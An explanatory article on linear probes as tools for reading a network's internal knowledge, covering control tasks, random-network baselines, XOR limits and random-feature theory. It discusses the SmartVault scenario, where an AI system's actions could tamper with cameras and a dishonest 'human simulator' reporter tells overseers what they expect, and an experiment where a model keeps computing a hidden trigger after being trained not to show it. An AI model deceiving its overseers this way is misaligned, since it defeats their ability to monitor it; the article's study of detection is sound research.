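# Restricting Knowledge Readouts to Linear Probes

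## What is a linear probe, and why would anyone insist on one?

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers train on a neural network's internal numbers to find out what information the network holds. To answer one fixed question, such as "is this statement true?", it takes a weighted sum of those numbers and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Some researchers use far more powerful models for the same job, but many prefer linear probes because they are weak. They reason that a model that can only add things up cannot compute the answer itself, so the answer must already be in the network. This reasoning is popular, but how far it holds is less clear.

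### Activations and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, called its activations. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer then computes a separate list for each token. A layer and a token position together identify one list, such as the one at layer 20 for the last token of the question. This list is a vector, h, often with thousands of entries, and it represents a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

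In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to its input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes the activations at a given layer as the initial encoding of the input plus the outputs of every component up to that point. So a vector from the middle of the network mixes the raw input with whatever the network has computed so far. This causes much of the trouble with probes, because the activations can contain the information needed to work out an answer even when they don't contain the answer itself.

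A probe is a function that researchers train to predict some property from such a vector. The network's own weights stay frozen; only the probe's parameters change. A linear probe has the form

s(h) = w·h + b

where w holds one weight per activation, w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products, and b is a constant. For a yes/no question the probe answers yes when s(h) is above zero.

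In a toy network with two activations, suppose a probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −1. An input with activations (3, 1) scores 2·3 − 1·1 − 1 = 4, which means yes. An input with activations (1, 3) scores 2·1 − 1·3 − 1 = −2, which means no. The points that score exactly zero form the straight line 2h₁ − h₂ = 1. Training only determines where this line lies and which side means yes. With thousands of activations, the boundary becomes a flat surface of many dimensions, which can separate more than the two-dimensional picture suggests but still can't bend. A nonlinear probe can have a boundary that bends. The usual choice is an MLP probe, a small neural network with one or more intermediate layers of its own.

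To find w and b, researchers need examples with known answers. The most common method, logistic regression, converts the score s into a probability of yes, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In the toy case, a score of 4 becomes 98% and a score of −2 becomes 12%. The method then penalizes the probe by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. If the correct answer for the second input is no, the penalty is 0.13; if it is yes, the penalty is 2.13. A computer adjusts w and b to make the total penalty over all the examples as low as possible. With a linear probe, this search can't get stuck short of the lowest total, so an unlucky search can't be the cause of a poor result, as it can with an MLP probe.

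A probe with thousands of weights can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on a few hundred examples, so success on the training examples proves little. Researchers therefore test the probe on held-out inputs, which weren't used to fit it, and report either accuracy, the share of correct answers, or AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a random yes input scores higher than a random no input. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

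Accuracy and AUROC can differ for the same probe. Suppose three held-out yes inputs score 4, 1 and −0.5, and two no inputs score 0.5 and −2. With the threshold at zero, the probe classifies three of the five correctly, an accuracy of 60%. The yes input scores higher in five of the six possible yes-no pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Lowering the threshold to −1 would raise the accuracy to 80% but leave the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

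*LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to a language model's answers, uses logistic regression as its linear probe. It pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer, feeds the question and answer to the model together, and takes the activations at the last token. It fits a separate probe at every layer, picks the layer with the best AUROC on a development set, and then scores that layer's probe on a test set. The two sets are separate because picking the best of many layers is itself a kind of fitting.

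### The SmartVault

One reason to read a network's knowledge from its internals, rather than rely on its outputs, comes from AI safety. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. The machinery that guards the diamond is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. The system searches over many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

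Some sequences only look good. For example, one might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. A good predictor would forecast that footage correctly, and its computation would have to account for the tampering to do so. In that sense it "knows" something that nobody can see on the screen. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knows", but they use informal signs, including that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact and that this improves the predictor's forecasts.

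To get at this knowledge, they add a reporter, a second function that takes the predictor's activations and answers questions about the world, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it only on cases they can judge themselves, and two very different reporters would do well in that training.

- The **direct translator** maps what the predictor has concluded into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the points that the diamond occupies and checks whether they lie inside the vault. This is the honest reporter.
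- The **human simulator** takes the predicted footage and works out what a person who watched it would believe. This is the dishonest one.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers as long as people can see what happened, so they fit the training data equally well. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator fits even better, because it reproduces those mistakes. But when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

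The SmartVault is a thought experiment. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a version that researchers can run. They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt, and then tried to recover the right answers from the activations. In place of the thought experiment's general-purpose reporter, they used linear probes, each of which takes the activations of a single layer and returns one number. They compared seven methods of fitting these probes. One method needs no search. It subtracts the average activations of the false examples from those of the true ones and uses the difference as w.

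### When the reporter does the work

The human simulator reaches its answer by its own reasoning, from footage that the predictor supplies. A reporter can do the same with any fact, and when its answer is right, this is hard to distinguish from honest reporting.

Suppose a language model reads "17 × 23 = 391". Its early activations must carry the digits, because the later layers have no other source for them. A probe that can multiply could read the digits from those activations and label the equation true, even if the model never multiplies anything. Testing on held-out equations would not reveal that the probe was doing the multiplication, because real arithmetic works equally well on new equations. Its high accuracy would therefore reflect only the probe's ability. This is called probe-side inference, which is work the probe does to reach an answer that the model had not reached itself.

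Christiano and colleagues warn that a reporter with unlimited computing time could read the predictor's inputs and re-derive all of its results from them. When the link between human concepts and the predictor's internals is very complicated, a reporter can in effect "make up" the structure its evaluators are looking for.

This matters a great deal in the vault, though not to someone who only wants correct answers about multiplication. The vault's owner needs a reporter for the cases where the predictor has detected something that people, and the tools they can train unaided, would miss. A reporter that relies on its own inference can do well on all the cases people can check and then fail on the ones they would miss.

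Some current tools, such as activation verbalisers, carry this risk. These are language models fine-tuned to answer free-form questions about another model's activations. As Barez and colleagues point out, a verbaliser may reconstruct the original input from the activations and infer its answer from the reconstruction, and recent studies have found that such failures are severe and common.

### The linear remedy

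The obvious response is to make the reporter too weak to infer anything. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complicated or slow reporters, among other approaches. A linear map is about as simple and fast as a reporter can be.

Linear probes are older than this use of them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used them to study what the middle layers of image classifiers contribute. At each layer, they fitted a linear classifier to predict the image's category. The classifier computes one weighted sum per category, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities. Alain and Bengio made sure that the probes did not influence the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error on validation images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last of the sixteen blocks they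 measured.

That result reflects an improvement in the form of the information, since no layer can add information about the image beyond what the pixels contain. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file in hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person spot a lion in time to react. The final step of an image classifier is a linear map, so a linear probe at an earlier layer measures how close the information there is to a form that the final step could use.

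Alain and Bengio used the linear probe as a measuring instrument. Later researchers have also treated its weakness as a safeguard against probes that solve the task themselves. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) says one practical virtue of linear probes is that they are "hard to confuse with a large task-solving network", and warns that a positive result from an arbitrarily flexible probe may reflect the probe's own power. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), a study of whether models keep track of direction and angle, uses linear probes because a nonlinear one might "solve the task independently". Barez and colleagues argue that success with a complex probe may show only that a property is computable from the activations, which is a weaker claim than that the activations encode it.

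The viewpoint study also tried nonlinear probes in preliminary experiments. They were more accurate overall, but the comparison between models and the pattern across layers did not change. The extra accuracy could come from knowledge that the linear probes missed or from computation that the nonlinear probes did themselves, and accuracy figures alone do not show which.

### Two questions

The case for linear probes thus rests on two assumptions, soundness and completeness, named after the properties in logic. Soundness means that if a linear probe answers accurately on held-out inputs, the network had already reached the answer. Completeness means that if the network has reached an answer, some linear probe can read it. Researchers test separately whether the network goes on to use what a probe finds, by intervening on the activations and checking whether the output changes.

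A failure of completeness would be dangerous in the vault, because a probe that found no trace of tampering would then offer little reassurance. When a probe has low accuracy, either the information is absent or the probe is too weak to extract it. Which is likelier depends on how networks store information. The linear representation hypothesis holds that they store features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that a substantial fraction of the work simply assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools. The survey separates a strong version, that networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Only the strong version would give a general reason to expect completeness,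 and even then overlapping directions could blur the readout. The survey also lists several published counterexamples to the strong version. The weak version is a much safer claim, but it gives no guarantee about any particular fact an overseer might care about.

Soundness has looked doubtful from the start. In one of their first experiments, Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before it was trained. Its weights were still random, so it had learned nothing about digits, yet the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through its layers.

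## What does a linear probe's success prove about the network?

High accuracy alone can't establish soundness, as Alain and Bengio's untrained network shows. Random layers can rearrange the pixels into a form that suits a linear probe, which then learns the rest of the task itself. Defenders of linear probes therefore need further reasons to credit the network, and they have three: a linear probe has little capacity to learn a task on its own, some questions are too hard for it to answer alone, and some answers become readable only once the network could have computed them.

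### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe's own learning. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. They trained probes on about 40,000 sentences, using first-layer activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model.

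The control task keeps the sentences and the 45 tags but assigns the tags at random, one to each distinct word. If "dog" gets tag 17, it has that tag in every sentence. Nothing about English predicts these assignments, so the network can't have learned them. A probe can do well only by identifying the word from the activations and memorising its tag. It can still score highly on held-out sentences, because most of their words also occur in the probe's training sentences. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

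| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP probe score almost the same on the real tags. But the MLP probe also learns 92.8% of the random tags, so it could have reached most of its real score by memorising which tag each word usually has. The linear probe has less capacity to memorise, but it still learns 71.2% of the random tags. Shrinking the hidden layer helped restrain the MLP probe, but dropout, the most popular method at the time, did not.

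The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP probe often mistook singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural ones. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP probe found signs of a proper noun and signs of a plural separately in the activations and combined them. If they are right, this is probe-side inference on a small scale, and the linear probe did less of it.

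Hewitt and Liang's second task was to find, for each word, the word that it grammatically depends on. They used a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. It reached 89.0% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for an MLP probe. The MLP probe did even better on the random version of the task (93.0%), so its selectivity was negative. But even after tuning every probe for selectivity, Hewitt and Liang found that MLP probes did better on the real task, and concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax.

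High selectivity can show that a probe did not succeed by memorising labels. Barez and colleagues take it to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property. That goes too far, because a control task measures how well a probe memorises rather than how well it infers. The earlier probe that reads the digits of "17 × 23 = 391" and multiplies them might be unable to memorise arbitrary labels. It would then fail the control task and count as highly selective, even though it does all of the arithmetic itself.

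A common variant of the control, which trains the probe on random labels, shows even less. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict which answer the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 would eventually give to a multiple-choice question. An attention probe, a nonlinear type that pools activations from many tokens, was right 88% of the time, and a linear probe 32%. An identical attention probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, and the paper concludes that its probes read out information and do not perform extra computation. But no probe can predict labels that follow no pattern, so the control would have had the same result if the attention probe had been solving the questions itself. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a similar control on a parity task, where its probes scored almost 100% with the real labels and between 49.8% and 50.2% with shuffled ones. This guards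 against mistakes such as test labels leaking into training, but it gives little evidence about whether the network or the probe did the computing.

Another problem is that the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the network, with no separate classifier, and it scored 74% on random part-of-speech tags. By the usual reading, this made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the network contributes nothing to a control task. Hewitt and Liang's own figures fit this explanation, since the same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, probably because individual words are harder to identify from the second.

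### The same probe on an untrained network

Another control keeps the labels but replaces the network with an untrained one of the same design. Hewitt and Liang also fed ELMo's word vectors through layers with random weights and got 96.3% on part-of-speech tagging, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turned the idea into a statistical test. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper trained linear probes at each layer of BERT, a language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences. It then randomised BERT's weights 100 times and trained the same probes on each random copy. If k of the 100 copies do at least as well as the real network, the p-value is (1 + k)/101, so the lowest possible is about 0.01.

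Every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The later layers did show a clear upward trend. On part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. According to the paper, the other layers also contain the information, but much of it is already linearly available in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

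A third experiment used linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the random copies kept the trained word vectors, and only the later weights were random. Probes on the word vectors alone had an R² of about 0.45, meaning they accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end. So the trained layers do contribute something, but comparing the probe only with guessing would have led researchers to credit those layers with geographic information that was already in the word vectors.

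Linear probes sometimes do about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) applied them to a network that designs molecules and to an untrained copy of it. The probes predicted every chemical property essentially as well from the untrained copy. Even for drug-likeness, the property that training had rewarded, the two scores were within 0.005 of each other. The molecule's structure, which the network receives as input, was enough for the probes to make these predictions.

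When a probe predicts better from a trained network than from untrained copies of it, training must have made the difference. But the trained network may only have put the information needed for the answer into a more convenient form, leaving the probe to make the last inference.

### Questions too hard for the probe

Olli Järviniemi, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2024 forum discussion that computational hardness limits how much of the work could be left to the probe. Suppose a language model receives a large number n that is the product of two primes, p and q, with p the smaller. If a linear probe on the model's activations reliably gives the remainder when p is divided by 3, even for values of n it was not trained on, then the model must have done nearly all the work of factoring n.

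The remainder when p is divided by 3 is a good target because n's own remainder does not determine it. For example, 35 and 77 both leave a remainder of 2, but their smaller factors, 5 and 7, leave 2 and 1. As far as anyone knows, there is no general way to get the answer for large n that is much easier than finding p. A linear probe performs a few thousand multiplications and additions, which is far too few to do that. If a weighted sum of the activations gives the answer, then the network must have done the factoring when it computed the activations from n.

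Järviniemi acknowledged that the model might do nine of the ten layers of computation a problem needs, and the probe the tenth. The model would then not quite have solved the problem, but he considered that close enough. He also granted that a model that has found p might not have represented the remainder of p divided by 3, since it may not need it.

Unlike selectivity, this argument covers inference as well as memorisation, but it depends on the question being hard. If a weighted sum of the raw input can answer the question, or even give a good guess, the network may have contributed little or nothing. In a brief informal test, Järviniemi asked a model for the median of seven numbers, and also tried a version of the prompt that made it refuse. A probe found the right answer about equally well in both cases, which he took as a sign that the refusing model was still doing the task. His example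 list was 23, 15, 33, 30, 25, 21 and 28. Its median and average are both 25, and an average is a weighted sum, so a probe that averaged the numbers would have looked just as good whether or not the model had found the median.

Järviniemi ran a larger, more careful test in *An experiment on hidden cognition* (2024). He invented user profiles and a complicated rule, called the trigger, for sorting them. For a man, the trigger is on if he is employed and has a doctorate, or is unemployed and married. For a woman, it is on if she is a premium user with a secure connection, or is not a premium user and is not 45 years old. Half the profiles met the rule. A linear probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, could detect the trigger with 74% accuracy before the model had any training on it. Järviniemi then fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples to include the word "surprise" in its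 answer whenever the trigger was on. After that, the probe's accuracy reached 100% from layer 13.

The probe could reach its 74% accuracy before training without the model knowing the rule. With the frequencies in Järviniemi's data, guessing from gender alone is right about 65% of the time. Counting two points for being a woman, one for being married and one for having a doctorate, then guessing yes at two points or more, is right about 70% of the time. The model tracks such facts about the user anyway, so the probe only has to add them up. The rise to 100% after training is much better evidence that the model computes the trigger, but without the earlier measurement we couldn't distinguish this rise from the accuracy the probe already had.

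### When the answer becomes readable

For easier questions, the timing of a probe's success can provide some of the evidence that a harder question would. If the same kind of probe fails at one moment and succeeds at a later one, even though the network had the whole question both times, then something in the network has probably changed in between.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) traced this in small arithmetic puzzles. CoT stands for chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before its answer. A typical puzzle is "A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=?". After three worked examples, the model writes out the steps, finding that C is 3, then B is 5, then A is 6. The models solved the puzzles with nearly 100% accuracy.

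Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable. Each probe predicted one of the ten digits, and was trained on 10,000 puzzles and tested on 2,000. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that 1+2 makes 3. The researchers recorded the first position at which a probe at any layer exceeded 90% accuracy.

In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes for this type of puzzle reached only 18% for A, 23% for B and 51% for C before the reasoning began. During the reasoning, all three rose to 100%. Each value first passed 90% in the equation where the model states it, typically a few tokens before the digit. All nine models that the study compared on a two-step version of the puzzle showed the same pattern. Values that needed no calculation, such as B in "B=2", were fully readable from the start.

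Some puzzles contained a useless equation, such as "C=4+5" where A doesn't depend on C. The probes for that variable never got above 44%. This is the study's closest thing to a control for whether the probe does the arithmetic itself. The digits of the useless sum were in the input like all the others, so a probe that added them itself should have got this sum right too.

The probe may still have supplied the last step itself, as with factoring. Just before the model writes that A is 6, it has written "1+5", and it may have gathered both digits into a single vector. The probe could then add them, because a weighted sum can add two numbers. Keeping the test sums out of the training set stops the probe from memorising answers but not from adding, although the mixture of plus and minus signs in the puzzles makes adding harder.

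The same comparison can be made across layers instead of over time. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) probed transformers for the final answer at every layer. When a model answered directly, probes could not read the answer in the early layers, but it became steadily easier to read towards the output. When a model had already written out its reasoning, probes could read the answer at every layer, because the written reasoning had made the problem simple.

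Timing is limited evidence for two reasons. An early probe failure shows that the network has no answer yet only if the network would have stored that answer in a linearly readable form, which is the completeness assumption again. And an answer that becomes readable just before the model writes it may only be preparation for the next token. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) therefore treats the final answer and the imminent output as separate signals. The distinction hardly matters in the arithmetic puzzles, where the model states its answer a moment later and readers can learn it without a probe, but it matters in the SmartVault, where the owner wants facts that the system never outputs.

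### Whether the network uses the answer

When a linear probe succeeds on a hard question, most of the computation needed to answer it must have happened before the probe. The probe's success does not show whether the network then uses the result.

Kudo and colleagues used activation patching to find out which activations the model relied on. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on one puzzle and stored its activations, then ran it on a second puzzle and replaced some of its activations with the stored ones. If the output switches to the first puzzle's answer, the replaced activations affect the result. In the two-step puzzles, replacing activations in the written reasoning could switch the final answer, while replacing those in the question had little effect. The clearest case was the equation "B=2+3" in the question. Probes could already find B there about half the time, far more often than A, yet replacing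 those activations had almost no effect on the value of B that the model later wrote. The model used the copy of the equation in its own reasoning. In models from other companies, the question had a weak influence.

The last stage of Järviniemi's experiment also separated what a probe can detect from what the model acts on. He trained the model to answer normally whether or not the trigger was on. After about 200 examples, the word "surprise" had almost disappeared from its answers, but a linear probe could still detect the trigger with about 90% accuracy. After 10,000 examples, accuracy was about 85%, still above the 74% measured before the model had learned the rule. Järviniemi was unsure what the 90% meant. The model might still have been evaluating the whole rule without acting on it, or it might have kept only fragments of the calculation, which the probe then added up.

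## What can a linear map work out for itself?

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer, so it can combine several features into an answer that the network itself never computed. It can easily compute some combinations but cannot compute others, and simple algebra is enough to tell which.

### Logic

A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of the features it can read separately. For example, if one weighted sum of the activations gives feature a and another gives feature b, adding the two sets of weights produces a weighted sum that gives a + b. When a and b are yes/no features, equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, a probe with a suitable threshold can compute many logical functions of them. Each function below is true exactly when its score is above zero.

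| Function | Score |
|---|---|
| a AND b | a + b − 1.5 |
| a OR b | a + b − 0.5 |
| a AND NOT b | a − b − 0.5 |
| at least k of n features | f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ − k + 0.5 |

For AND, a + b is 2 when both features are true and at most 1 otherwise, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the cases. With k = 2 and n = 3, the last row is a majority vote of three features.

These recipes require the sum for each feature to be close to 0 or 1. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish such features from those that a threshold can merely separate, and show that AND can fail for the latter. Suppose the readings for a and b are (1, 1) when both are true, (5, −1) when only a is true, (−1, 5) when only b is true, and (−1, −1) when neither is. A threshold at zero classifies each feature correctly. But (1, 1) is the average of the other three points,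 so any linear score at (1, 1) is the average of the other three scores. If a linear probe's score is below its threshold at those three points, it is also below the threshold at (1, 1), so the probe cannot compute AND.

XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two features is true, is out of reach even with perfect readings. Suppose there were weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c for which w₁a + w₂b + c is above zero exactly when XOR is true. The four possible inputs would then require:

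- a = 0, b = 0: c ≤ 0
- a = 1, b = 1: w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0
- a = 1, b = 0: w₁ + c > 0
- a = 0, b = 1: w₂ + c > 0

Adding the top two lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0, and adding the bottom two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. No numbers satisfy both, so no such probe exists. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that a linear probe can't compute equality, the negation of XOR. XOR and equality are the only two of the 16 possible yes/no functions of two features that a linear probe can't compute. If all four inputs are equally common, a linear probe's best accuracy on XOR is 75%, which it can reach by computing OR, which is wrong only when both features are true.

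The proof also covers the multiplication example. "17 × 23 = 391" and "18 × 23 = 414" are true, but swapping the two results makes both equations false. If the activations only store the numbers side by side, each number adds its own contribution to the probe's score. The two true equations contain the same numbers as the two false ones, so both pairs have the same total score, and the probe can't score both true equations above zero and both false ones below. If a linear probe does get all four right, the network must already have combined the numbers in some way.

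Neuroscientists face the same limit. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a navigation task in which the reward's direction depends on the XOR of two cues. A linear decoder can't recover that direction from cells that each respond to only one cue, but it can recover it from cells that respond to the combination.

### Weighing evidence

Many inferences, unlike XOR, involve adding up clues that each favor one answer regardless of what the other clues are, and a linear probe can do this perfectly.

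Suppose the owner of the SmartVault wants to know whether someone has tampered with the camera, and the odds are even before any evidence comes in. The predictor keeps track of three facts because each one helps it forecast the footage. The timestamps skip, which is 3 times as likely with tampering as without it. Something briefly covered the lens, which is 4 times as likely. The alarm stayed silent, which is half as likely. These three numbers are called likelihood ratios. Suppose also that the clues are conditionally independent, meaning that for anyone who already knows whether there was tampering, one clue gives no information about the others. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior odds by the ratios:

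1 × 3 × 4 × 0.5 = 6

The odds of tampering are now 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7, or about 0.857. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

0 + 1.099 + 1.386 − 0.693 = 1.792

A linear probe can compute this sum, and logistic regression's formula turns it back into 0.857.

The probe also has to account for a clue's absence, which is evidence too. If timestamps skip in 30% of cases with tampering and 10% of cases without it, a skip multiplies the odds of tampering by 3, and the absence of a skip multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. In natural logarithms, a skip adds about 1.10 and its absence subtracts about 0.25. The probe gets both values by including −0.25 in its constant and giving the clue a weight of 1.35. Logistic regression can learn such weights from labelled examples without being given the likelihood ratios.

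This result is as old as the theory of linear classifiers. Minsky and Papert (1968), in *Linear Separation and Learning*, derived it and showed that no other way of using the clues has a lower error rate when they are independent. They called it "astounding that this is achieved by a linear formula".

It is also the central counterexample to soundness. The predictor in this example may represent the three clues without combining them. Nothing in its computation would then track tampering, so it wouldn't count as knowing about the tampering by the informal signs that Christiano and colleagues use. The probe, which does all of the inference from the clues itself, still outputs a probability of 0.857 and is right in six out of seven such cases.

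More clues can make the probe much more accurate. If a layer holds 101 independent clues that each agree with the truth 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. A layer with thousands of activations has room for that many clues. A probe can therefore be almost perfectly accurate on a question whose answer the network never computes, as long as the network represents enough relevant facts.

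Real clues overlap, so the gain is usually smaller. Minsky and Papert warned that independence is "a most stringent condition". Logistic regression can cope with some overlap because it fits all the weights together. If two features are copies of each other, it can split the weight between them, whereas Minsky and Papert's formula would count the same evidence twice. But logistic regression can't handle a clue whose meaning depends on another clue. In Minsky and Papert's extreme example, the first clue is a coin toss, and the second matches it in one class and is its opposite in the other. Neither clue alone gives any information about the class, but together they determine it. This is XOR again, so a linear probe on the two clues gets at most 75% right.

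### Memorising

A linear probe can also memorise its training examples, and how many it can memorise depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, a straight line can separate three points in all eight possible ways, provided the points don't lie on one line. In d dimensions, the same is true of d + 1 points in general position, which excludes coincidences such as three points on a line or four on a plane. A linear probe has d weights and a constant, or d + 1 adjustable numbers. Choosing a target score for each point gives d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns, which always have a solution when the points are in general position.

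With more points, some labellings become impossible. Thomas Cover's theorem of 1965 counts the ones that remain. For p points in general position, a linear probe can fit

2 × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, d)]

of the 2^p labellings, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For four points in a plane, this comes to 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. The four combinations of a and b are four such points, and the two missing labellings are XOR and equality.

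Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Each way of separating the old points gives one way of separating the larger set, or two if the boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift can then put that point on either side.

A linear probe on d activations can fit exactly half of all labellings of p examples when p = 2(d + 1), or roughly 2d. When d is large, the share it can fit falls very steeply around that value. For a layer with 5,120 activations, the halfway point is 10,242 examples. Orhan's approximation implies that a probe on this layer could fit about 99% of all labellings of 10,000 examples, but fewer than 1% of all labellings of 10,500.

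Researchers often train probes on far fewer examples than that. Meta's language model Llama-2-13B has 5,120 activations per layer, and one experiment on whether it stores XORs used 2,400 training statements. If the statements' activations were in general position, a linear probe could have fitted any labels, so a perfect score on those 2,400 would have been no evidence that the model stores XORs.

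Held-out testing detects memorising if the inputs are truly new, but it doesn't detect a probe that combines evidence itself. Skipped timestamps point to tampering just as strongly in the test footage, so the probe's weights work equally well there. Accuracy would fall only if the clues stopped tracking the truth, for example if a thief learned to keep the timestamps intact. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set contains no such cases.

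### Random features

The XOR proof assumes that the probe's only inputs are a and b. A real layer's activations usually contain more than that, because its neurons compute nonlinear functions of earlier layers' outputs. A weighted sum of enough nonlinear functions can approximate almost any function, even when the nonlinear functions are random.

Rahimi and Recht turned this into a learning method in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008). The method draws K nonlinear functions of the input at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the weights of their sum, as a linear probe on an untrained layer does. For a broad class of target functions, they proved that the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many random functions. On three datasets, the method came close to the accuracy of AdaBoost but needed more functions. AdaBoost picks its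 functions one by one to suit the data. The result helps explain why Alain and Bengio's linear probes improved as images passed through layers with random weights.

Reservoir computing applies the same idea to sequences. It feeds a sequence into a recurrent network, which carries its state forward from step to step, and trains only a linear readout of that state. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2018), in *Echo state networks are universal*, proved that such networks can approximate any system with fading memory, in which older inputs matter less. *Approximation Bounds for Random Neural Networks and Reservoir Systems* (2020) extended the result to randomly generated recurrent weights.

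These theorems show that with a fixed number of inputs and enough random features, a linear readout can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes. They don't by themselves make linear probes useless as a safeguard, because the number of features needed can be enormous. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) worked out what such a readout can fit when n inputs all vary at once. With between n and n² random features, it can do no better than a linear function of the inputs. With between n² and n³, it can also fit quadratic functions, and each further power of n adds one degree. In their simulations with up to 100 inputs, the readout failed to beat a constant guess on a simple quadratic function.

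The XOR of two inputs a and b equals a + b − 2ab, so it is a quadratic function. As a rough guide, a random layer with n inputs needs more than n² neurons before a linear probe can read the XOR of any two inputs from it. For 20 inputs that is 400 neurons, which any modern language model has. For 5,120 inputs it is about 26 million, far more than any layer in Llama-2-13B has. So a wide layer can let a linear probe read many combinations of a few features, but not all combinations of thousands.

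More complicated functions are harder still. With inputs coded as +1 and −1, the XOR of several features is, up to sign, their product. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) shows that the squared weight a random feature typically puts on a product of k inputs out of n shrinks like 1/nᵏ. With 100 inputs, that is about one in ten thousand for a product of two and one in ten billion for a product of five. *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (Hsu, Sanford and colleagues, 2021) shows that the number of random features needed depends on how steep the target function is and how accurate the approximation must be. If steepness and accuracy stay fixed, the number grows only as a power of n, but it can grow exponentially if they increase with n.

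A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Yehudai and Shamir (2019) proved in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* that approximating a single ReLU neuron with large weights can take exponentially many random features, or exponentially large weights on them. Ordinary training learns such a neuron easily. So a linear probe on a random layer can easily compute simple combinations, but it is far from able to carry out a long chain of reasoning.

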